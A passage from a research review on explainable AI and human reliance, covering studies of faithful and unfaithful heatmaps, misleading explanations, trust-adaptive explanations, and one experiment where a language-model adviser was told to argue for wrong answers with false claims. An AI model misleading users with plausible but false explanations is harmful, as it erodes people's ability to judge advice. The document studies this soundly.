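Whether a description was correct made much less difference. Readers can spot a false description only if they know the species or compare each detail with the picture, but they can easily see that three photographs of different-looking birds are inconsistent. Some of the photographs' effect may also come from the scoring rule. An expert who has correctly named a Tennessee warbler and then sees three more Tennessee warblers has good reason to reject the label "orange-crowned warbler".

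The combined distance is hard to interpret because squaring removes the signs. Correct photographs raised the experts' RAIR by helping them accept right labels, but lowered their RSR by making them give up right answers of their own, for a score of 0.32. If RSR had risen by as much as it fell, the score would also have been 0.32, even though the photographs would have improved both measures.

The researchers also varied the wording, using "definitely" or "clearly" in some explanations and "might be" or "appears to be" in others. This had no significant effect on RAIR or RSR. When asked which wording they preferred, 31 participants said it should depend on how confident the AI was.

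Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) later analysed the same answers in *Imperfections of XAI*, using a method that allows for differences between individuals. Across both formats combined, correct explanations raised RAIR and lowered RSR. The paper also reports that people who think mainly in words reacted differently from those who think mainly in pictures. That result deserves little weight because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The average accuracy it gives for verbal thinkers who saw correct descriptions, 63.5%, is higher than the averages for both the experts (60.7%) and the non-experts (50%) in that group, which is impossible.

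### What expertise changes

Morrison and colleagues divided participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts using a short bird test that was easier than the main task. The experts averaged 84% on the test, and the non-experts averaged 39%.

| Group and format | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, descriptions | 48.2% | 56.9% |
| Experts, photographs | 45.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-experts, descriptions | 6.3% | 45.8% |
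| Non-experts, photographs | 8.3% | 43.0% |

The AI alone was right 50% of the time. Experts working with it scored higher than the AI alone and higher than they did unaided, which is called complementary performance. Non-experts, who had little knowledge to add, improved far more than experts but still scored lower than the AI alone.

Everyone in the study saw explanations, so there is no way to tell how much the explanations contributed to the experts' success. Experts who saw only the labels might have done just as well.

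Non-experts were less accurate when the explanation was incorrect. Their accuracy fell from 49.3% to 36.7% with photographs, and from 48.8% to 42.9% with descriptions. Most of the drop must have come from rejecting correct labels, because non-experts rarely knew the answer themselves.

Morrison and colleagues found no significant difference in non-experts' RSR between correct and incorrect explanations, but this finding is based on very little data. RSR counts only cases where the person's first answer was right and the AI was wrong, and the accuracy figures imply that non-experts got only 46 of their 636 first answers right.

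Expertise therefore changes which mistake people are likely to make. A non-expert who sees a strange explanation may reject a right label without knowing the correct answer. Experts are more likely to know the answer already, so they more often have a right answer to give up when a good explanation supports a wrong label. Even so, the experts in this study kept their right answers more often than the non-experts did.

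### Bad reasons for right advice

Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Explanations considered harmful*, focused on right advice with a bad explanation. They gave 22 master's students in artificial intelligence 19 logic puzzles and a simulated version of ChatGPT that suggested an answer to each. Thirteen of the suggestions were right. Seven of these came with a sound explanation and six with a misleading one, which gave an irrelevant reason for the right answer. One puzzle asked which word did not belong. The AI correctly chose "flowers" but explained that the other words were colours, when the real reason was that they were all names of flowers.

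Students gave fewer correct answers when the explanation was misleading (p < 0.001), even though the advice was just as accurate. Their confidence did not fall significantly. Cabitza and colleagues call this the "XAI halo effect", in which people judge the advice by the quality of the explanation. They contrast it with the "white-box paradox", in which people follow wrong advice because the explanation is plausible.

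The experiment is less conclusive than its p-value suggests. The sound and misleading explanations belonged to different puzzles, so the puzzles with misleading explanations may have been harder. The researchers also interpret the steady confidence to mean that students did not realise the explanations were misleading. But a student who rejected the right answer because of its explanation must have noticed something wrong with the explanation. The study also found that misleading explanations harmed weaker students more, but it compared only the top and bottom quarters of the class, about five or six people each.

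A bad explanation does not always make people doubt the advice. Chen and colleagues, who ran the tutoring study, cite an earlier experiment in which most people who saw a flawed explanation of a correct decision tried to reconcile the two. In the flower puzzle, a student who did this might reason that "rose" and "violet" are also colours and accept the answer.

*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of right advice with a wrong explanation because the researchers assigned the explanations at random. They asked 160 people from the United States to decide whether buildings were Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants had read a short description of each style but were not experts. A quarter worked alone, a quarter saw only an AI's label, a quarter saw the label with a correct explanation, and a quarter saw the label with an incorrect one. The label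 was always right. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and the incorrect ones described visible features in terms of a different style, which made them hard to catch by looking at the building.

People who saw correct explanations classified 92.5% of the buildings correctly, compared with 86.0% for those who saw incorrect ones (p = 0.021). Those who saw only the label scored 87.9%, not significantly different from the group with incorrect explanations. The label was always right, so these percentages are also the rates at which people followed it. People usually followed correct advice even when the explanation was wrong, and incorrect explanations reduced accuracy little, if at all, compared with no explanation.

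### What people learn from a wrong explanation

Spitzer and colleagues were mainly interested in how participants performed after the main task. Participants classified six buildings without help, then 12 in the main task, then another six without help.

| Help in the main task | Before | Main task | After | Descriptions of the styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
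| Label | 51.6% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Label and correct explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Label and incorrect explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

(The scores before the main task follow from the later scores and the changes that the paper reports.)

The paper's data only weakly support its conclusion that incorrect explanations impair people's ability to do the task on their own afterwards. People who had seen incorrect explanations scored 9 points lower at the end than people who had seen correct ones, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.085), and they had already scored almost 7 points lower at the start. They improved by 11.2 points and the group with correct explanations by 13.7, a gap that chance could easily produce. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, a 2026 paper on how to evaluate explanations, repeats the conclusion in its review of earlier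 work.

Both groups did better at the end than people who never had the AI's help. The correct labels seem to have taught participants something about the styles, even when the explanations were wrong.

The last column gives better evidence of lasting harm. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions for accuracy. People who had seen incorrect explanations scored about 8 points lower than those who had seen only labels (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple tests). They also scored lower than the other two groups, but not significantly. So they may have learned to recognise the buildings while picking up false ideas about what defines each style. This would matter to an art student in an exam, or to anyone who later has to explain a decision or judge an unusual case.

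The experiment may understate the problem, because participants could open a correct description of the styles at any time during the main task. They also had only twelve buildings from which to learn a false rule, and nobody tested them again a week later.

### Explanations borrowed from another model

In *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022) varied the quality of both the AI and its explanations in a task where the advice was a number instead of a label. They had 167 online workers predict the final grades of Portuguese school pupils from facts such as their absences and their parents' jobs. Participants made a prediction, saw the AI's, and could then revise their own. The researchers call the difference between a participant's first and final predictions the "response shift" and treat it as a measure of trust, although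 it is closer to a measure of reliance.

Some participants used a good AI, which had a typical error of 2.9 grade points, and others used a poor one, which had a typical error of 4.1. In a practice round of 30 pupils, they saw the true grades and could learn how accurate their AI was. Some saw no explanations, and others saw LIME charts of the facts that had raised or lowered the predicted grade. An explanation counted as good if it came from the model that had made the prediction and poor if it came from the other model, regardless of what it showed about the pupil.

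With the good AI, people who saw good explanations made smaller final errors than people who saw poor ones or none. They also changed their answers less than people who saw no explanation. This is one of the more encouraging results for explanations, because people seem to have chosen better when to change their answers.

With the poor AI, people made smaller errors when shown good explanations than when shown poor ones, but not significantly smaller than when shown none. People changed their answers less with poor explanations than with good ones or none, perhaps because the charts visibly didn't fit the predicted grade. For example, most of the bars might lower the grade even though the prediction was high.

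No type of explanation produced a significantly larger response shift than showing none, so the results don't support the claim in the paper's discussion that explanations of any quality increased the shift.

The findings also need replication. Shafti and colleagues divided the participants into 12 groups of about 14 and compared average results for each pupil. This method does not account for differences between the people in each group, so a few careless participants could make one kind of explanation look significantly worse.

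### When a more correct explanation helps

These studies suggest that if people accept advice more readily when its explanation is good, a better explanation helps when the advice is right and harms when it is wrong. The overall effect depends on whether explanations improve for correct advice, incorrect advice, or both.

Suppose an AI is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases. People accept its advice 80% of the time when the explanation is good and 60% of the time when it is poor, whether or not the advice is right. (These numbers are invented.)

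| Explanations | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Good for right advice, poor for wrong advice | 68 |
| Always good | 62 |
| Always poor | 54 |
| Poor for right advice, good for wrong advice | 48 |

A designer who starts with explanations that are always poor and makes them all good gains 8 right decisions. But a designer who starts with explanations that are good only for right advice, and then improves the rest, loses 6. The general formula for the change is

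(R − W) × (80% − 60%)

where R is the number of cases with right advice in which the explanation gets better, and W is the number of such cases with wrong advice. More correct explanations improve decisions overall if the improvements fall mostly on right advice.

The bird study is consistent with this. Its AI was right about half of the birds, and the study used equal numbers of correct and incorrect explanations for right and wrong labels, so benefit and harm should roughly cancel out. The later analysis of all 136 participants found no significant effect of explanation correctness on final accuracy.

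The formula assumes that someone who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer, as they must on a yes-or-no question. When there are many possible answers, they often still get it wrong. A non-expert who couldn't name the bird anyway does no worse by accepting a wrong label, which is why correct explanations raised non-experts' scores even with such an unreliable AI.

The size of the effect depends on how much people react to the quality of the explanation, which is the gap between 80% and 60% in the formula. With bird descriptions, the gap was close to zero. It may also be small when people can see the answer for themselves. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an earlier image experiment in which people often succeeded despite heatmaps that marked the wrong place, probably because they recognised what was in the picture.

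The effect of an explanation may also depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people solving visual pattern puzzles recovered from the AI's mistakes least often when a language model explained the answers, though the differences were not significant. In another task, people given one kind of explanation agreed most often with the AI's correct predictions and recovered most often from its wrong ones.

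How well explanations help people tell right advice from wrong depends on whether good explanations come mainly with right advice. The X-ray model's explanations were generally much less accurate when its suggestions were wrong. Kayser and colleagues chose images to cover the whole range of explanation quality, so good explanations of wrong advice were probably more common in the experiment than in ordinary use. A fluent language model's explanations may be less useful for spotting wrong advice. In Kim and colleagues' quiz, participants rated the explanations of right and wrong answers as almost equally good justifications, so they could not use their impression of an explanation to decide which answers to reject.

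## Explanations that misreport the model

An explanation can be true of the case but wrong about the model, as when it cites a cardinal's crest but the model relied on the bird feeder. Checking whether an explanation is faithful requires testing the model itself.

### How researchers test faithfulness

One test is to remove whatever the explanation marks as important. If a heatmap marks a dog's ears, a researcher blanks out the ears, runs the model again and measures how far its score for "dog" falls. Researchers usually keep removing pixels in the heatmap's order of importance and rate the heatmap by how fast the score drops. A reverse version keeps only the marked parts and checks whether the model gives the same answer.

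A picture with parts removed is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the score may fall just because the picture looks odd. Some researchers avoid this by retraining the model after each removal, but then they are testing a slightly different model. The result also depends on what fills the hole, and different tests can give conflicting results. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), which studied written explanations of answers about images, found almost no correlation (below 0.2) between scores from removal tests and those from another kind of faithfulness measure.

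The other approach is to build a task in which the cause is known. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) gave reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. Nothing else in the text predicted the label, so a model that got over 97% of the reviews right must have used those words. The paper then examined the model's attention weights, which set how much each word contributes inside the model and which people often read as an explanation. The articles received 8.6% of the weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words, so anyone using the weights to understand the model would have missed that it relied only on the articles.

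With real data, researchers rarely know what caused a network's output. They often use boxes that people have drawn around the object in each picture, and give a heatmap a high score if it falls inside the box. This compares the heatmap with what a person would look at. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that the network may be using something else, in which case a heatmap that marks the object looks correct but misreports what the network used.

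### Why users rarely notice

Like the people who drew the boxes, users can see whether a heatmap covers the dog, but not whether the model used the dog to make its prediction.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 online participants to decide whether an AI had labelled pictures correctly. About half judged labels for everyday categories and half judged labels for dog breeds. Everyone saw the AI's confidence. Some also saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a common method that uses the classifier's internal activity. Others saw heatmaps from a separate program that finds the most eye-catching object in a picture. That program had no connection to the classifier, so its heatmaps could be faithful to the classifier only by luck.

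| Shown with the label | Accuracy, everyday categories | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and unrelated heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |

People did about as well with heatmaps unrelated to the classifier as with real ones, though they rejected the AI's labels more often when the heatmaps were unrelated. Nguyen and colleagues note that real heatmaps often just marked the main object, whether the AI was right or wrong.

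People's opinions of heatmaps are also a poor guide to how faithfully the heatmaps reflect the model. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) found only a weak correlation between human ratings and a removal-based faithfulness score.

Showing users a faithfulness score might help. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested this with 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, who looked at pictures of butterflies and chest X-rays. Each picture came with a heatmap explanation and a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the heatmap matched the model's behaviour on slightly altered copies of the picture. Participants then said whether they would recommend the model. The researchers had invented the models, heatmaps and scores, and told participants that every model was 97% accurate.

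People who knew the subject recommended models whose heatmaps marked the places they themselves would have looked at, even when the score was close to zero. People unfamiliar with the subject tended to rely on the score.

The experts' behaviour, which Han and colleagues call a bias, is only partly a mistake. If the score is high and the heatmap marks the background, the model probably does use the background, and an expert should reject it. But experts are wrong to recommend a model because of a sensible heatmap when the score is near zero, since that heatmap is no evidence of how the model works. The finding about non-experts is less reliable. One of the main analyses kept only those who had misclassified all four pictures. Someone guessing between two answers would do that one time in sixteen, so the group was probably small and unusual.

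### Highlights on offensive tweets

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) reports an early experiment that varied how faithful the explanations were to the model and recorded both what people said about the AI and what they did. Participants played a social media administrator looking for offensive tweets. They labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled the same 15 with a classifier's help, though the second set was described to them as "very similar". Of 327 participants, 286 gave valid data.

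There were three classifiers, which were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. The worst was a copy of the best, trained on reversed labels. Some participants saw four highlighted words that had driven the classifier's label, some saw four words picked at random, and some saw no highlights. To check that the first kind was faithful, the researchers gave each classifier only the four highlighted words. It reproduced its original label at least 97% of the time with the faithful words, compared with 72% to 77% with the random ones. (Tweets averaged about 14 words, so four random words would often include an important one.)

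| Classifier | Highlights | Reported trust (1 to 5) | Switched to right labels | Switched to wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% accurate | Faithful | 2.7 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| | Random | 2.7 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| | None | 3.0 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 76% accurate | Faithful | 2.6 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| | Random | 2.2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| | None | 2.6 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 3% accurate | Faithful | 1.9 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
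| | Random | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| | None | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

The last two columns give shares of the cases where the person's first label differed from the classifier's. The column for right labels is therefore RAIR, and the column for wrong labels is 1 minus RSR.

With the 76% classifier, random highlights lowered reported trust, while faithful highlights did not change it compared with showing no highlights. People who saw random highlights switched to right labels somewhat less often, though this may be chance, and they switched to wrong labels about as often as everyone else. So there is no sign that their lower trust protected them from the classifier's mistakes.

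With the 97% classifier, people reported the most trust on the questionnaire when they saw no highlights, but those who saw faithful highlights most often gave up a right answer for the classifier's wrong one. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people were in different states of mind during the questionnaire and the task. The words that matter statistically to a classifier are often not the reasons a person would give, so the highlights may have disappointed people who stopped to think about the system. While working through the tweets, the same people may have accepted a label because it came with some kind of reason. Psychologists had found in the 1970s that people comply with small requests more often when they hear a reason, even an empty one.

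This explains a difference that may be due to chance. A classifier that is right 97% of the time makes at most one mistake in 15 tweets, and many participants never saw one. The 0.36 comes from four switches in 11 opportunities, and the 0.06 from one switch in 17. Papenmeier and colleagues report the difference as significant, but an exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.06, before any correction for the many other comparisons. They describe their behavioural results as ambiguous and say that the measure needs validating. The figures for switching to the worst classifier's right labels also rest on few cases, because that classifier was almost never right.

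People rated their own understanding highest for the 97% classifier without highlights, even though it gave them no reasons. They rated the 3% classifier as much less predictable than the 97% one, although it was equally predictable. Anyone who noticed that it was nearly always wrong and chose the opposite label every time would have scored 97%. Faithful highlights did not raise the 3% classifier's ratings.

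The biggest limitation is that the unfaithful explanations highlighted random words. People can see that a highlight on "my" or "then" is senseless even if they know nothing about the classifier, so trust may have dropped because the highlights looked like nonsense. An explanation that looks sensible but is wrong about the model would be much harder to spot, and Papenmeier and colleagues left that case to later research.

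### Do better faithfulness scores help people?

Researchers who develop heatmap methods routinely compare them by faithfulness score, assuming that a higher score makes a heatmap more useful. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption with 1,150 online workers and six methods. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests, so participants had to rely on what they had learned about how the classifier worked.

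Heatmaps helped people predict the answers of a classifier that separated huskies from wolves by the background, snow or grass. In the last test, people who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted its answers correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had studied without heatmaps. Heatmaps helped less with a classifier that told two families of leaves apart. With a classifier for kit foxes and red foxes, none of the six methods made a significant difference.

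Faithfulness scores did not explain this pattern. The heatmaps were no less faithful on the foxes than elsewhere, and on the other two tasks some of the methods with the best scores were among the least useful. How alike the marked regions looked in the two classes was a better predictor. A heatmap shows which part of the picture is important, but not which feature of that part matters. If it marks the background, people can easily see the difference between snow and grass, but if it marks the ears of both foxes, they still have to work out whether the classifier uses the ears' length, shape or colour.

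Colin and colleagues also gave some people heatmaps that did not come from the classifier, and concluded that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Their results support this for the husky and fox images, but for the leaf images, people given these heatmaps did slightly better than people given none.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how well each heatmap overlapped with the box that people had drawn around the object, and how often participants who saw the heatmap correctly judged whether the AI's label was right. The correlation between the two was never higher than 0.22. This is limited evidence about faithfulness, because overlap with a box measures agreement with people, and the calculation covered only pictures that the AI had labelled correctly. In a 2026 comparison of three heatmap methods, Kares and colleagues found that the best method depended on whether the methods were judged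 by people's ratings, people's performance or mathematical scores.

Faithfulness could still matter a good deal. Heatmaps from real methods also differ in how blurred, scattered or complicated they are, and the methods' faithfulness scores are often close together. Either of these could hide a benefit from faithfulness.

### Heatmaps that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* avoided both problems by using artificial heatmaps that differed only in accuracy. Its 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, predicted how a simulated AI would label a series of curves. Each curve varied at random, and the researchers added either a peak, which made it Class A, or a valley, which made it Class B. The random variation included bumps of similar size, so the added peak or valley was hard to find by eye.

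A heatmap marked the region that had determined the label. One group saw it in the right place, while for the others the researchers shifted it sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the region. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Heatmap correctness | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the rule afterwards |
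|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 of 48 |

Participants scored significantly lower with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% accurate than with perfect ones, but scores hardly differed between the two lower levels. The researchers think this suggests a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which a heatmap is so misplaced that further errors make no difference. Nobody in the two lower groups scored above 75%, while the group with perfect heatmaps split into people who did very well and people who did little better than chance.

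A simpler reading is that accuracy could not fall much further. People shown 70% heatmaps were already within five points of chance. The researchers' test ruled out a further fall of 10 points, but a fall that large would have taken people well below chance. The results would look much the same if accuracy had declined steadily until it reached 50% and then levelled off.

The comparison between the 85% and 100% heatmaps was inconclusive. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower with the 85% heatmaps, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Going from 85% to 70% lowered accuracy by another 8.1 points, a significant drop. The two drops are similar in size, but the first is less certain, mainly because scores in the 100% group were so spread out. This uncertainty matters because the researchers think real explanation methods could plausibly differ from each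 other by about as much as the 85% and 100% heatmaps do.

Only 23 of the 51 people with perfect heatmaps got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right. The heatmap showed them where to look, but not whether to look for a peak or a valley. They had to learn that from the feedback, and 31 of the 51 described the wrong pattern, such as the overall trend of the curve. Six wrote only about the highlighted areas, not the curve under them. Some of the random bumps may also have disguised the peaks, so even someone who knew the rule might have missed a few.

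Eleven of the 23 who did well could not name the rule. They may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to describe them.

People with bad heatmaps often didn't realise how little they had learned. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With the 70% and 55% heatmaps, 40% and 37% agreed, although these groups were on average barely better than guessing. People who rated the explanations more highly were more accurate only when the heatmaps were perfect. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people were about equally satisfied with an agent whether its explanations were empty or useful, and their satisfaction was almost unrelated to how many errors they made (a correlation of −0.07). Their ratings of how much the explanations had explained were more closely related to their errors (−0.32).

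Everyone in the curve experiment had a heatmap, so the experiment cannot show whether a misplaced heatmap is worse than none. The 70% heatmaps may have drawn people's attention to the wrong part of the curve, or they may have given people too little useful information.

### From understanding to reliance

Papenmeier and colleagues measured trust and whether participants changed their labels. The curve experiment instead used a proxy task to measure understanding. Its participants had no advice to accept or reject, and the AI was always right, so they never had to decide how to respond to an AI error.

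Someone who understands a model still has to recognise when its method will fail and act on that. Suppose a person has learned that the husky classifier answers "wolf" whenever there is snow. They can predict its answers almost perfectly, and when it labels a dog in the snow "wolf", they know that the label is poor evidence. But to give the right answer, they also need to know something about dogs and be confident enough to overrule the AI. People can succeed at one of these steps and fail at another, as in Casolin and colleagues' bird study, where the photographs that helped people predict the AI's mistakes also led them to accept more of those mistakes.

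*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured both understanding and reliance. It tested counterfactual explanations, which describe how the case would have to differ for the AI to answer differently. People relied on the AI more when the explanation gave a range of values than when they had no explanation, but only if they could see all the relevant facts about the case. These results don't show whether understanding helped anyone catch a mistake.

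A direct test would use the two-step design and a model that is sometimes wrong for a reason people could grasp, such as relying on the snow. One group would see faithful heatmaps that marked the snow, another unfaithful heatmaps that marked the animal, and a third only the label. If understanding the model improves reliance, the first group should reject more wrong labels than the other groups and still accept as many right ones.

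## Order of decisions, feedback and repeated use

An explanation's effect may depend on whether the person has already chosen an answer, whether they ever learn the correct one, and how well the AI did on earlier cases. Most experiments vary none of these, so their results may not apply to a workplace where any of them differs.

### Answering before or after seeing the advice

Much of the evidence so far comes from two-step designs, although many real systems show their advice immediately. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs.

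The 298 participants did the same task as in Spillner and colleagues' 2025 study of text, charts and highlights. They predicted which of 15 university students would drop out, with help from an AI that was right about 11 of them. In the one-step design, 152 people saw the AI's prediction immediately. In the two-step design, 146 people gave their own answer before seeing it. About half of each group also saw an explanation, which listed the three facts that best fitted the prediction and highlighted them in the table. Nobody learned during the task whether an answer was right. Participants rated their trust in the AI after the last student.

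(The people in the two-step design appear to be the earlier study's no-explanation and highlight groups, so the two studies are not independent.)

| Average trust (1 to 5) | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 3.25 | 3.09 |
| Two-step | 3.20 | 3.34 |

In the one-step design, people who saw explanations reported less trust than people who did not, while in the two-step design they reported more. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own, but the two differed significantly from each other (p < 0.01). Researchers who ran only one of the designs could have come away with opposite impressions, depending on which one they ran. Spillner and colleagues think this could be one reason earlier findings about explanations and trust conflict.

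People who felt they knew enough to judge the students reported more trust with the two-step design, while those who felt they knew little reported more with the one-step design. Someone who has already worked through the data may recognise their own reasoning in the AI's answer and think better of it.

Explanations did not significantly affect how often people accepted wrong predictions, but the two-step design raised the odds of acceptance by a factor of about 1.6. This is surprising because researchers have recommended that design to make people think for themselves. It reduced over-reliance in a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, and in another study, veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they had answered first. After seeing their result, Spillner and colleagues suggested that participants had put real effort into the first answer and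 were then more open to a second opinion. Every participant saw the same four wrong predictions, so the result may depend on the particular students in those cases.

The correlation between people's trust in the AI and how often they agreed with it was only 0.25, so trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement. A trust questionnaire given in one design is therefore a weak predictor of reliance in that design, and a weaker predictor of reliance in the other.

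Spillner and colleagues recommend testing a system in the workflow where people will use it. This is sensible, but a test of a one-step workflow cannot show which answers the AI's advice changed. Adding a group that works without the AI would show the average effect of the advice, but not who changed their mind.

### Trust from one case to the next

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured trust repeatedly instead of once at the end. Their participants went through the same loop for each of 30 problems:

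1. The person answers alone.
2. The AI gives its answer and its confidence.
3. The person keeps or changes their answer.
4. The person learns the true answer, and so whether they and the AI were right.
5. The person rates from 0 to 10 how much they trust the AI to help with the task, given everything so far.

People carry their level of trust in the AI from one problem to the next. If the AI misleads someone on problem 7, they might lower their trust rating from 7 to 4 and then reject good advice on problem 8, even though the two problems are unrelated.

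Some participants were graduates answering school science questions, and others were doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time. Some of the graduates instead had an overconfident version that was right 64% of the time.

When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher. Across the tasks, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95. This is much higher than the 0.25 in the student study, but Srinivasan and Thomason grouped the decisions by trust rating and correlated the averages, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Some of the relationship may also come from differences between trusting and wary people,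 not from changes in any one person's trust.

They then tried adjusting the explanations to the person's trust. When trust was below 5, the AI added a supporting explanation for its answer. When trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation, with one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. When trust was from 5 to 8, people saw only the answer and the confidence. For example, when the AI diagnosed a seven-year-old boy with acute laryngitis, the supporting explanation was that he had a hoarse voice and a recent cold. The counter-explanation was that pain in his right tonsil might suggest tonsillitis.

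GPT-4o wrote both kinds of explanation for every possible answer, right or wrong, so neither kind was a sign that the AI was right. Any benefit had to come from showing the explanations at the right moment.

Srinivasan and Thomason report that showing people supporting explanations only when their trust was low reduced inappropriate reliance by 9% to 38% across three settings, compared with showing only the AI's answer and confidence. These figures cover only problems where trust was low and the person's first answer differed from the AI's. In the corresponding high-trust cases, counter-explanations reduced inappropriate reliance by 19% to 36%.

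"Inappropriate reliance" here is the share of correct advice that people rejected plus the share of wrong advice that they accepted. Because the two shares have different denominators, a 38% reduction in their sum does not mean 38% fewer mistakes. Accuracy in the low-trust cases improved by 10% to 19%.

Showing the same explanations every time worked less well. Doctors who saw a supporting explanation with every diagnosis made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see explanations come across many misleading ones and stop believing them.

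The explanations may not deserve all the credit for the improvement. People who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer. In a separate experiment, a 10-second pause after the advice reduced over-reliance when trust was high, without any explanation. Nobody tested the same pause when trust was low. (A message saying that the AI was thinking, shown for 10 seconds before its advice, did not help.)

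Another weakness of the comparison is that the researchers could randomly assign people to groups but could not control when participants' trust was low. Someone's trust on problem 20 depends on what they saw in the first 19, so the low-trust cases in the two groups may differ in other ways. A few wary people could also account for many of those cases. When the researchers averaged the results by person, most groups had fewer than ten people with enough low-trust or high-trust cases to include.

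A further test used a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, with 30 people in each group. When trust was very low or very high, accuracy was 67.8% with the adjusted explanations and 58.4% without them. Under-reliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and over-reliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%.

Using the rule outside a laboratory would require measuring or estimating how much the user trusts the system. Asking for a rating after every decision would be tiresome, and estimates are not yet good enough. The best estimate from people's past interactions correlated at about 0.5 with their actual ratings, and no method reliably detected moments of very low or very high trust. The rule also treats all high trust as a problem. If an AI is right 98% of the time, a trust rating of 9 is sensible, and counter-explanations would mostly give people reasons to doubt correct answers.

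### Advisers that were always wrong

The loop also depends on people learning the true answer straight away, which rarely happens at work. In exploratory analyses, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that people who received feedback tended to rely on an AI more over time, but less after a bad experience with it. People without feedback showed neither trend.

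In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on how well people can judge an adviser with and without feedback. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if it were shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which was a language model in the first three experiments. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. They warned participants only that the adviser might not always be correct.

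In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant adopted its answer.

The 123 students in the first experiment learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% of them adopted the adviser's answer if the adviser had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 students had the same conversations without feedback, and the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

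These rates are high partly because the fifth conversation was about a question on which the participant had little confidence. The third experiment, with 420 students, used the question each student had most confidently answered correctly, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. The researchers also randomly assigned who received feedback, and gave some students a one-line hint stating the adviser's answer instead of a conversation.

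| Gave up a right answer | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

People took the adviser's record into account only when they had feedback. Without feedback, the differences between advisers could easily be due to chance. Conversations were more persuasive than hints, at 42% against 17% overall. Giving reasons made wrong advice more convincing, as written explanations had in earlier experiments.

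Feedback also led people to trust an adviser with a perfect record. When that adviser then gave wrong advice, 67% of those who had received feedback followed it, compared with 38% of those who had not. This is over-reliance by the usual definition. Fok and Weld instead grade the strategy behind a decision, and by that standard following the adviser may have been reasonable, because the adviser had just been right four times out of four, twice on questions that the participant had confidently got wrong. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

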